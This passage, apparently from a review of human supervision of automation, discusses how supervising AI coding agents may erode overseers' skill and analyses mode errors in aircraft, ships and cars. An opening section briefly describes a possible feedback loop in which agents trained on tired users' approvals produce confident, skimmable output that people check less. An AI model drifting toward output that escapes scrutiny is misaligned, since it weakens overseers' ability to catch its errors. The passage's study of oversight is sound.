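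None of these figures measures how well people monitor agents, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching nearly every serious error or very few. The logs also do not show when a developer reads the output carefully and rightly decides to do nothing.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal and check the agent's work at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users start to rely on shortcuts. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed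 that code was correct if it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that arises because developers often train AI models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim, and users would then check it even less. Bainbridge did not consider this risk, since the machines of 1983 did not learn from their operators' approval.

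This position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence is uneven. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied developers supervising coding agents, but other studies of shortcuts concern users of generative AI who took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Some of the evidence for lost skill also comes from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study does not show that a developer who supervises an agent for a year becomes worse at finding its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe the training loop as potential.

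They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents may be changing too fast for people to keep up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt how they supervise, but it doesn't show whether they keep their skills.

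One of the paper's proposals is for an organisation to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches, which usage data doesn't measure. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors would therefore have to be rare, or supervisors would have to know about them, and either could affect the result. Some of the other proposals avoid this problem, such as having people regularly do the task without AI or record their own decision before seeing the agent's.

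### When is it reasonable not to check?

A missed failure does not prove that the supervisor was careless. Checking takes time, as in Sheridan's sampling problem, and when failures are rare most checks find nothing. Take some invented figures for a coding agent's permission requests. A proper check takes 30 seconds, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 80% of the harmful ones. Checking saves time on average only if:

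0.001 × 0.8 × time to repair the harm > 30 seconds

The repair would have to take more than 37,500 seconds, or about ten and a half hours. With these figures, it makes sense to approve a small edit without reading it if undoing it would take a minute, but not a command that could delete a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. A supervisor who could recognise those actions could concentrate on them and approve most of the others without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest limiting requests for approval to actions that need human judgment.

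The calculation depends on knowing how often the automation fails, and it is hard to estimate the rate of rare failures from experience. If one action in 100 were harmful, a user would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 harmless actions in a row. After such a run, many people would probably guess that the failure rate was much lower than 1%. A mistake may also harm someone other than the supervisor who saves time, such as the crew of a friendly aircraft when the supervisor is a Patriot operator.

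The calculation also treats each check separately. Skipping one check barely reduces a person's skill, but someone who skips nearly all of them gets little practice at finding faults. The 80% detection rate may then fall, which makes the next check look even less worthwhile.

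## What is a mode error, and what kinds are there?

Checking a machine helps only if the user understands what it is doing and how it will respond to the next input. A user makes a mode error when they act as if the machine were in a different mode from the one it is in. Psychologists first described these errors in people using machines much simpler than autopilots.

### Slips at the keyboard

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 errors, 200 of them from his own collection. His theory is that people store familiar actions as patterns, which he calls schemas. An intention activates the relevant schemas, and each one starts when the right conditions arise. Slips can begin at three points:

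- **Forming the intention.** A person may misjudge the situation and do something that would suit a different one. Mode errors belong here.
- **Activating a schema.** Someone goes to the bedroom to change for dinner, undresses and gets into bed out of habit.
- **Triggering a schema.** A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three".

The name "mode error" comes from text editors with two modes. The letters a user types go into the document in text mode but are treated as instructions in command mode. On one experimental editor, a user who typed "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of recovering it.

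Norman also counted some errors that had nothing to do with computers. In one, a person picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Woods and colleagues would not call this a mode error, because the person had not confused two modes of the telephone. Their definition requires a machine that gives one input several meanings, as well as a user who has lost track of which meaning applies. Norman's category is wider because it covers any action that suits a situation the person is not in.

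Woods and colleagues also doubt that a mode error is simply a slip, and Norman's own account partly supports them. He wrote that in these cases people form the intention, choose the action and carry it out properly, but misjudge the situation. This description is hard to reconcile with his definition of a slip as an unintended action. It also suggests why mode errors are hard to catch. People notice many slips because what they did differs from what they meant to do, but someone who makes a mode error has pressed the key they meant to press, and nothing looks wrong until the machine responds.

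### The campaign against modes

Larry Tesler, a programmer who joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1973, wanted to eliminate modes from text editors. His *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* describes an editor called NLS, in which commands began with a verb. To delete a word, users typed D for "delete" and W for "word", then pointed at the word. After the verb, the editor had to enter a mode in which it waited for the rest of the command. Outside text entry, almost every keystroke or click changed the mode.

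Tesler reversed the order. If the user selects the word first, the editor can delete it on command without waiting in a special mode. Moving text was harder because it involves two places, so Tesler split it into two commands, "cut" and "paste", and let users do other things in between. Gypsy, an editor that Tesler and Tim Mott finished in 1975, worked this way. In a 1981 comparison by Terry Roberts and Tom Moran, experienced Gypsy users took two-thirds as long as experienced NLS users to complete a set of tasks. The two editors differed in other ways too, so modes may not account for the whole difference.

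In 1981 Tesler defined a mode as a lasting state of the interface that does not belong to any particular object and whose only role is to determine how the interface interprets input. This definition excludes the clipboard, which stores the text a user has cut. But the effect of "paste" depends on what the clipboard holds, and critics of Gypsy objected that users might forget what it held and lose it by cutting something else.

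Raskin's definition, reproduced in DePaul University's *Modes*, would also cover the clipboard. An interface is modal for a given action if its response depends on its current state and the user's attention is not on that state, so the same program can be modal for a distracted user but not for an attentive one. Tesler takes a similar view of drawing programs, accepting modes if they fit a metaphor, such as picking up a brush, and the program shows the mode where the user is almost certain to be looking.

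### Modes that change without a command

Sarter and Woods extended the concept of mode error to automation that can change its own mode. They describe three things that can cause a change:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator input | The pilot presses the button for vertical speed mode |
| Reaching a preset target | The autopilot levels off and holds 9,000 feet |
| A protection function | The automation leaves vertical speed mode because the aircraft's speed is nearing an unsafe value |

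Changes of the second and third kinds are indirect mode transitions, which the operator does not directly command, although the operator's input can cause them. Woods and colleagues describe an airliner with at least five ways into a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines idle and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. Only two of the five involve choosing the mode explicitly. In another, the pilot selects a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its old target altitude. The automation is already in a mode for acquiring the old altitude, and the new setting puts it into OPEN DESCENT. A pilot who did not know how close the aircraft was to the old target would have no reason to expect this. This route into the mode contributed to a crash near Bangalore.

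In a text editor, users have to type something to make a mode error, so all mode errors there are errors of commission. A pilot using an autopilot can also make an error of omission by failing to step in. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, because the autopilot can carry out a long sequence of tasks before a wrong setting has any visible effect.

The supervisor has to keep track of armed modes as well as active ones. Suppose an aircraft is holding its altitude with an approach mode armed, ready to take over when the aircraft meets a radio beam from the runway. A pilot who has forgotten the armed mode knows what the aircraft is doing now but is wrong about what it will do when it meets the beam. When there are two pilots, each also needs to know what the other has entered. According to Woods and colleagues, missing just one such fact can make the machine seem to act on its own.

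Modes also differ in what they govern. Degani, Shafto and Kirlik (1999), in *Modes in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish three types:

- **Interface modes** determine how the interface behaves. The text and command modes of an editor are an example.
- **Functional modes** determine which function the machine performs, as when an office machine can fax, copy or print.
- **Supervisory modes** determine how far the person and the machine are each involved in controlling the process.

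This classification does not depend on what causes a mode to change, so a mode of any type could in principle change indirectly. Supervisory modes matter most for function allocation because a change of mode changes who is doing the work, as with a car's cruise control.

### Cruise control as a state machine

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, model a cruise control as a finite state machine, which is a list of the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table shows the model's five states in simplified form.

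| State | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Off | Driver | Switch on: 2 |
| 2. On | On, no speed stored | Driver | Press "set speed": 5 |
| 3. Standby | On, speed stored, not engaged | Driver | Press "resume": 5 |
| 4. Override | Engaged, but the driver is pressing the gas pedal | Driver | Car slows to the stored speed: 5; brake: 3 |
| 5. Active | Engaged | Cruise control | Press the gas pedal: 4; brake: 3 |

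Switching the system off returns it to state 1 from any state. The change from state 4 to state 5 when the car slows to the stored speed is the only one that happens without the driver pressing or switching something at that moment.

Now suppose a driver is doing 30 miles per hour through a town with the cruise control switched on, but cannot remember whether it has a speed stored. The driver presses "resume":

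- In state 2 there is no speed to resume. The model gives the button no effect here, so the car carries on at 30.
- In state 3, with 60 stored from an earlier stretch of highway, the cruise control engages and the car accelerates towards 60.

The car that Andre and Degani describe has no display for the cruise control, and the on-off switch is in the same position in both states. The driver therefore cannot tell which of the two will happen.

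An incident that happened to Degani himself prompted their analysis. Driving on a highway on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, which put the system in state 4. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast down the ramp and slow for a curve into a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car jolted forward. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was empty at that hour.

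In state 2, the car would have kept slowing after he released the pedal, as he expected, whereas in state 4 it slowed only until it reached 40. Between 60 and 40 the car behaved the same way in both states, so he would have had no warning even if he had watched the speed carefully.

Andre and Degani show that even a driver who understands the system perfectly cannot predict what releasing the pedal will do without remembering what happened earlier. This result depends on their rule that people should be able to keep track of the system's state from a display, without using memory. The rule is a reasonable design standard, but drivers do have memory, and one who had set the cruise control thirty seconds earlier would probably have known what would happen.

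### Confusion, error and surprise

Several terms describe different parts of what happened on the ramp:

- **Mode awareness** is the ability to track the current mode and anticipate the next one. Degani lost it during the ten miles at 60.
- **Mode confusion** is a mistaken belief about the mode. He thought he had ordinary manual control of the speed.
- **Mode error** is behaviour that would suit another mode. He released the pedal and planned to coast.
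- **Automation surprise** is an event in which automation does something unexpected, or fails to do something expected. The car surged at 40.

Confusion and surprise do not always occur together. If Degani had braked at 50, the system would have gone to state 3 and the car would have kept slowing as he expected. He would still have been confused about the mode, but no surprise would have revealed his confusion. Surprise can also occur without confusion about the label, as may have happened to the crew that climbed to 28,500 feet by mistake.

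Authors do not use the terms consistently. Andre and Degani call the ramp incident a "mode error" but refer to "mode confusion" elsewhere. They also define mode awareness as knowledge and understanding of what the system is doing and will do, while Sarter and Woods define it as an ability. Someone who could work out the mode but has not looked would therefore have mode awareness only under Sarter and Woods's definition. Some computer scientists use "mode confusion" for any mismatch between a machine's behaviour and the user's mental model of it, which would also cover the ramp incident.

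The term "automation surprise" varies the most in meaning. Andre and Degani call it "ill-defined" and report that people sometimes use it for the errors and problems that follow a loss of mode awareness. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use it for the crew's surprise at what the automation does or fails to do. In their account, a mode error or an indirect transition first creates a mismatch between what the crew believes and what the automation is set up to do, and the surprise comes when the crew discovers the mismatch. They report that crews generally discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through its target altitude, rather than from the displays. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

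### Two causes of lost mode awareness

Sarter and Woods name two main causes. One is a "buggy" mental model, the operator's wrong or incomplete idea of how the modes work. The other is opaque indications, which do not make clear what the automation is doing. They hold designers responsible for both, because designers did not foresee how much pilots would have to learn and gave them displays that take effort to interpret.

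The two causes can occur separately. In the ramp incident, Degani had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had nothing to remind him, but he mentions no misunderstanding of how it worked. A pilot who wrongly thinks that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the stored flight plan would misread even a clear label.

They can also make each other worse, because pilots use their mental model to decide when to look at the annunciator. A pilot who does not know that a new altitude setting can trigger OPEN DESCENT has no reason to look at the label just then. A more noticeable label might help, but the pilot would still have to understand what had happened.

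A correct mental model is not always enough either. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots could explain afterwards which modes had been active but had not recalled that knowledge in time to use it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and it doesn't fit neatly under either cause.

Andre and Degani list three things a person needs to predict what a machine will do next: a complete and accurate model of its states, awareness of the events that cause changes, and a record of which state it is in. The list makes "opaque indications" more precise by separating two kinds of missing information. Degani could observe the event that would cause the change, because the speedometer showed the car slowing to 40, but he had no record of the state. A display that named the current mode would give the pilot near the old target altitude that record, but the pilot would still need to know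 the rule.

Woods and Sarter later added a third factor, automation that acts without an immediately preceding instruction. They found the potential for surprises greatest when all three were present. The third factor differs in kind from the other two because people often want automation to act on its own. An autopilot that levels off by itself is useful and causes trouble only if the pilot does not expect this or cannot see that it has happened.

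### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

If the only evidence that the driver in the ramp incident had lost mode awareness is that he released the pedal, then saying he released it because he had lost mode awareness renames the error without explaining it.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this kind of objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that human factors researchers often replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into specific things they can measure. They also argued that such concepts cannot be disproved, because almost any failure can count as evidence for them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, but the argument applies equally to situation awareness and so to mode awareness.

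In a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports, and can test predictions based on them. They also insisted that awareness is distinct from performance. One pilot in Sarter and Woods's study performed well despite poor mode awareness. He was one of only four out of twenty who managed the automation correctly in an aborted takeoff, but he said that he had been trying to follow standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing.

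The reply works only if researchers can measure awareness without inferring it from the error they want to explain. Sarter and Woods reviewed three ways of measuring it and found a problem with each:

- **Ratings.** Pilots rate their own awareness. But people who have misjudged a situation often do not know it, and may need to see a recording before they accept it.
- **Questions during a pause.** The researcher stops the simulator, blanks the displays and asks what is going on. The questions themselves tell pilots what is relevant, so they may recall things they would not have thought of alone.
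- **Built-in tests.** The researcher adds an event to the flight that an aware pilot should respond to. This disturbs the pilot less, but it assumes that awareness and performance go together.

The third method is the most open to the criticism that it is circular, and Sarter and Woods chose it for their own study. They reduced the problem by questioning pilots during quiet periods and after the flight. From the answers, they learned that one pilot had done the right thing without understanding the automation.

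Sarter and Woods are closer to the critics than their use of the term suggests. They prefer to study the separate mental activities behind situation awareness, which is much the same as Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for specifics. Their two causes are a step in that direction. Investigators can check a claim like "The pilot did not know that selecting a lower altitude here would change the mode" by asking the pilot and reading the training manual, but they learn much less from "The pilot lost mode awareness."

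The critics seem right to object when the phrase is used as a finding after an accident and nobody has separate evidence of what the crew believed. Parasuraman and colleagues have the better case in experiments, where researchers can ask people about the mode before anything goes wrong. In the ramp example, Degani reported that he had forgotten the cruise control. His report is separate evidence from his releasing the pedal, so the explanation is not circular, although he gave it afterwards. Designers can use Degani and Andre's model to identify the danger without any concept of awareness. It shows that states 2 and 4 look the same to the driver but respond differently to the same action, which a designer could have worked out before anyone drove the car.

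## What part did mode errors play in accidents?

To attribute an accident to a mode error, investigators need to know which mode the machine was in and which mode the crew believed it was in. A recorder may have stored the actual mode, or investigators may have to infer it from how the aircraft or ship moved. The crew's beliefs are harder to establish. Survivors can describe them, and a cockpit voice recorder may capture a remark that reveals them, but sometimes investigators can only choose the most likely of several explanations. Five accidents between 1990 and 2017 show this range of evidence.

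### Bangalore, 1990: open descent

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 hit a golf course 2,300 feet short of the runway at Bangalore. The weather was clear and the engines were working normally. The crash killed 92 of the 146 people on board.

A pilot on the first of ten check flights for promotion to captain was flying by hand. A check pilot beside him set the targets on the flight control unit, the panel on which A320 pilots select modes. The autothrust, which controls engine power, was holding the speed at 132 knots. A case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, explains how the two relevant modes divide the work:

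- **Speed mode:** the autothrust varies the power to hold the target speed, and the pilot controls the path.
- **Open descent:** the engines idle, so a pilot flying by hand has to hold the speed with the nose, following guidance bars called the flight director.

A change from speed mode to open descent therefore transfers the function of holding speed to the pilot. If the pilot doesn't know this and keeps the nose up to reach the runway, the aircraft will slow down. The times below come from the flight recorder.

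| Seconds before impact | Speed in knots | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | About 132 | The pilot flying asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute; the autothrust leaves speed mode |
| 28 | 129 | An automatic voice calls "four hundred" feet |
| 24 | 125 | The check pilot remarks that they are in "idle open descent" |
| 23 | 125 | The pilot flying turns off his flight director |
| 17 | About 118 | The check pilot points out that his own is still on |
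| 9 | About 110 | Last moment at which full power could have prevented the crash |
| 7 | 106 | The pilot flying says "Hey, we are going down" and pushes the thrust levers forward |

Turning off both flight directors would have returned the autothrust to speed mode, but turning off one had no such effect.

The recorder did not store the altitude set on the panel, so nobody knows for certain how the aircraft entered open descent. Bhat (1990), the judge in charge of the inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the cause could not be identified. The Indian government held that the check pilot had most probably turned the wrong knob and entered 700 as an altitude instead of a rate of descent. Bhat had mentioned this as only one of several possibilities. As 700 feet was below the aircraft, the automation would have begun an open descent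 towards it. If the government was right, the accident began with a slip that caused an indirect mode transition. The mode error came afterwards, when neither pilot added power.

Sarter and Woods gave a different account in 1993. They wrote that the pilot put the aircraft into open descent without realising it, that the automation then descended too steeply to maintain its speed, and that the crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact. The recordings are compatible with the first claim, because neither pilot mentioned the change for eleven seconds. They contradict the second, because the aircraft lost speed and for much of the time was descending at only 600 or 700 feet per minute, with a pilot flying it by hand. They also contradict the third, because the check pilot named the mode 24 seconds before impact. Woods and colleagues corrected part of the account in 1994, explaining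 that the aircraft could not maintain both its speed and its path, but they repeated the ten-second figure.

The timing affects what kind of accident this was. Ten seconds before impact, the crew had almost no chance of recovering, but 24 seconds before impact they still had about 15 seconds to push the levers forward. Bhat therefore blamed the pilots for failing to do so "in spite of knowing that the plane was in idle/open descent mode".

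That wording may overstate how much the pilots understood. They knew the name of the mode, but neither mentioned the falling speed, and Bhat found nothing to suggest they had noticed it. They spent the time on the flight directors. Bhat's inquiry is also inconsistent about the second flight director. One passage concludes that the check pilot never turned it off, but a finding states that one of the pilots probably tried to and that it failed to go off. If the finding is right, the crew may have thought they had already restored speed mode, and so replaced one mode confusion with another.

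The displays gave the crew the information with little emphasis. The annunciator showed the engines at idle and the open descent mode in green, the colour for normal operation. No warning sounded when the autothrust reduced power to idle, and A320 thrust levers do not move when the autothrust changes power. However, Bhat considered the low-speed display excellent.

The *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, prints the inquiry's 85 findings with the government's replies. The inquiry found that simulator training did not cover the danger of open descent close to the ground. The government rejected this finding, replying that pilots learn to watch their speed in any descent. The inquiry and the government agreed that the crew had not followed procedure. The pilot flying had twice asked for 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, and the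 check pilot had not set it. Open descent cannot engage when the aircraft is below the selected altitude, so setting 6,000 feet would have prevented the crash.

### Strasbourg, 1992: an angle or a rate?

On the night of 20 January 1992 another A320, Air Inter Flight 148, hit a mountain in cloud while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft was at about 2,620 feet, where RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal altitude as 4,300 feet.

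The autopilot was flying, and the captain was giving it headings and a descent target through the flight control unit. That panel offered two pairs of modes, and a single button switched between the pairs:

- heading and vertical speed, in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute
- track and flight path angle, in which "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees

The captain had told the copilot that they would descend at 3.3 degrees. Air Inter's procedure was to select the second pair before turning towards the runway. The captain may have put this off because the air traffic controller was giving the crew headings to fly, which were easier to follow in the first pair.

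The descent rate for a given angle depends on groundspeed, the speed over the ground:

descent rate = groundspeed × tan(angle)

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the work of a French commission of investigation, gives an airspeed of 190 knots at impact and a path of about 11 degrees. At 3,300 feet per minute, an 11-degree path implies a groundspeed of about 168 knots, which is plausible because the aircraft was flying roughly into the wind. One knot is 101.3 feet per minute, so at that groundspeed a 3.3-degree path needs:

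168 × 101.3 × 0.0577 ≈ 980 feet per minute

The aircraft was therefore descending more than three times as fast as the captain had planned. The commission gave a lower figure for a normal descent, about 800 feet per minute, which corresponds to a groundspeed of 137 knots.

The match between 3.3 and 3,300 is the main evidence for a mode error. The commission could not establish with certainty what had happened, and it ranked three explanations:

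| Explanation | Commission's judgement |
|---|---|
| The captain thought he had selected flight path angle, but had forgotten to press the button or had pressed the wrong one | Quite probable |
| The captain knew that vertical speed was active, but entered "33" mechanically because he remembered it from the briefing | Quite probable |
| The button failed, or the panel sent the autopilot the wrong number | Not very probable |

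The commission rejected the idea that the pilots had dived deliberately, because they knew there was high ground below and had said nothing about descending faster. It also thought it unlikely that the captain had used the knob to set a rough value, meaning to correct it later, partly because the knob would have had to land on exactly 33 by chance.

Mode error and confusion about the mode usually occur together, but on the second explanation the captain would have made a mode error without being confused, because entering "33" would have suited a mode the machine was not in. Woods and colleagues' definition requires a user who has lost track of the mode, so by that definition this would not be a mode error. They were suitably cautious about Strasbourg, writing that the mistake "may have been" of this form.

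None of the three explains why the crew did not notice the descent, which lasted just under a minute. The vertical speed needle was at the end of its scale, and both it and the number beside it had turned amber. But the aircraft had turned too tightly and missed the line to the runway, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. The captain did notice the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes. Neither pilot called out the minimum height at nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, where the aircraft was already about 550 feet too low. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them.

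The commission found other things that made the crew's job harder. The pilots had prepared for a different runway and changed their plan shortly before the approach, as the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* also describes. The controller's guidance was sometimes ambiguous. The captain had flown about 160 hours on the A320 and the copilot about 60. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on such an aircraft to learn the limits of what they know about it.

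The commission could not show that the panel's design caused the error. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the commission's conclusion that the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed, because it made certain errors more likely.

### *Royal Majesty*, 1995: 34 hours in the wrong mode

A mode error can also develop slowly. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda with 1,509 people on board. No one was injured. The ship was about 17 miles off course, and its officers had not noticed. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the problem to a loose cable.

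A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals, and an autopilot used that position to follow a programmed route, correcting for wind and current. The officers monitored the autopilot and plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour. About an hour into the voyage, the cable came away from the GPS antenna. The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone and so does not account for sideways drift. The officers believed they were still getting satellite positions. Loss of a signal is not one of Sarter and Woods's three causes of mode changes.

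The receiver beeped for about a second and then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect that the positions were no longer valid, so its display on the bridge looked normal. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate, but both were now calculated from the same heading and speed, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. The 17-mile error built up over the voyage at about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel.

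The evidence for the mode error is strong. Investigators found the separated cable, the recorded positions matched dead reckoning, and the officers could say what they had believed. The officers had other ways to find the mistake. A second navigation system, which used radio signals from land, was working, but they did not regularly compare it with the GPS. They had left the depth sounder's alarm set to zero. Near the coast, the chief officer took a radar echo to be the buoy he was expecting, and the second officer reported passing the next buoy although he had not seen it.

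The Safety Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

### San Francisco, 2013: autothrottle in hold

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 resembles the one at Bangalore. On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco struck a seawall just short of the runway, and three passengers died. An experienced captain who was new to the 777 was flying, and an instructor was monitoring him. The ground equipment that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so they were making a visual approach.

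The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the captain selected the "flight level change" mode to descend. But the crew had already set the panel to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb towards that altitude. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, moving the levers by hand puts the autothrottle into "hold", and it then leaves them where the pilot put them. He told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the speed up. The speed fell to about 103 knots, when the target was 137.

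As at Bangalore, one flight director was off and the other on. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. The annunciator showed "HOLD", but neither pilot acted on it. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the crew did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet.

The mode error is better documented in this crash than in either A320 crash, because the recorder stored the mode and the pilot survived to explain what he had believed. The Safety Board included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in its probable cause. It also wrote that the system's complexity, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately, made mode error more likely. The mode error explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why two pilots failed to notice the speed for so long. The Safety Board's other causes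 address that failure: poor management of the descent, poor monitoring and a late decision to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the captain's lack of training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor and fatigue.

### *John S. McCain*, 2017: who has the wheel?

In the last case, the crew lost track of who was in control. Early on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was entering the busy waters near the Singapore Strait. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the speed while the helmsman kept steering.

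When the sailors moved the speed control to the lee helm, they moved the steering there too. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported that he had lost steering. The steering was working, but from the lee helm. The crew then tried to slow down. The controls for the two propeller shafts were no longer linked, so at first only one shaft slowed, which turned the ship further towards a tanker, the *Alnic MC*. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

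The steering system was in a backup manual mode, which allowed one console to take control without the other's agreement. The touch screens showed which console controlled what and whether the two shafts were linked, but the sailors did not interpret them correctly in time. Investigators reconstructed the transfer of control from the ship's data and the crew's accounts. It is safe to infer that the transfer was unintentional, because the captain had ordered something else and the crew reacted as though the equipment had failed.

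This is a mode error if "which console is in control" counts as a mode. It does under the definition used here, because the same turn of the wheel steers the ship in one state and does nothing in the other. The Safety Board named the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode only as a contributing factor, along with the crew's loss of situation awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering.

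### How firm are the attributions?

The table separates the evidence about the machine from the evidence about the people.

| Accident | What the crew apparently believed | Actual mode | Evidence for the mode | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore | Speed mode, for up to 11 seconds | Open descent | Recorded | Inferred from silence |
| Strasbourg | Flight path angle, on one explanation | Vertical speed | Inferred, almost certain | One of two likeliest hypotheses |
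| *Royal Majesty* | Satellite positions | Dead reckoning | Recorded positions and a loose cable | Officers' statements |
| San Francisco | Autothrottle holding speed | Hold | Recorded | Pilot's statement |
| *John S. McCain* | Steering at the helm but broken | Steering at the lee helm | Reconstructed from data and accounts | Helmsman's report at the time |

Evidence of what the operators believed is firm only in cases where they survived. Strasbourg is probably the best-known example of a pilot confusing two modes, yet it has the weakest evidence of that confusion. Evidence is also lacking for an earlier disaster, the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, because nobody on board survived. A Soviet fighter shot down the Boeing 747 in 1983 after it had strayed off its route. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, writes that this was "likely the result, in part" of pilots not recognising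 that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode.

Firm evidence that a mode error happened does not show how much it contributed to an accident. Bhat and the Indian government listed four things that would each have prevented the Bangalore crash, including setting 6,000 feet and pushing the levers forward earlier. Such a list cannot show which cause was most important, because the crash would not have happened without all of them. Which cause an investigator treats as most important depends partly on what the investigator wants to change. The Safety Board's emphasis on the Navy's oversight supports improving training, whereas an emphasis on the backup mode would support changing the console.

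### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators already know the outcome of an accident, and Woods and colleagues warn that this knowledge biases people's judgement of the decisions that led to it. Bhat wrote that the Bangalore crash resulted from what the pilots did not do during 25 seconds. To someone who knows that the aircraft will crash, it seems obvious what the pilots should have done in that time. But they were having to make sense of a strange mode and land the aircraft, and they had no reason yet to think that they had only seconds left.

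Recorders also limit what investigators can find. The Bangalore recorder stored the mode change but not the setting that may have caused it. No recorder stores where a pilot is looking, so investigators can establish that a label was displayed but usually not whether anyone read it.

A set of accidents leaves out the mode errors that pilots catch in time. If a pilot enters "33" in the wrong mode, sees the vertical speed and corrects it, there is no accident to investigate. In December 1991, the month before the Strasbourg crash, the captain in that crash was flying an A320 when it began an abnormal descent that reached 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled off. Investigators never explained that event, and it may have had nothing to do with modes, but it shows that he could notice a steep descent and stop it.

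The French commission learned that pilots in A320 training often confused the two descent modes but usually noticed quickly. It did not know how often this happened on airline flights. From reported incidents, it estimated that such errors went undetected for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would mean roughly 14 such errors. Over the same period, investigators had found only one flight control unit that sent the autopilot a wrong descent value.

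These figures support the commission's view that a human error was more likely than a faulty panel. They also suggest that even errors that lasted for some time usually did not end in a crash. But 14 is only a rough figure, because it depends on crews reporting their mistakes and leaves out errors that pilots corrected within seconds.

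## How often do operators lose track of the mode?

Researchers have studied how often pilots lose track of the mode, including lapses that have no consequences, by testing them in simulators, tracking their eye movements, reading their incident reports and observing ordinary flights. They found that pilots fail to look at a large share of mode changes and have gaps in their knowledge of modes. But this evidence doesn't establish how many mode errors occur per flight, and most of it dates from before 2010.

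### What pilots knew about a takeoff

Sarter and Woods tested both what their twenty pilots knew and what they did. Fourteen already flew the Boeing 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on that aircraft. Each pilot flew for about an hour, with an instructor acting as both copilot and air traffic controller.

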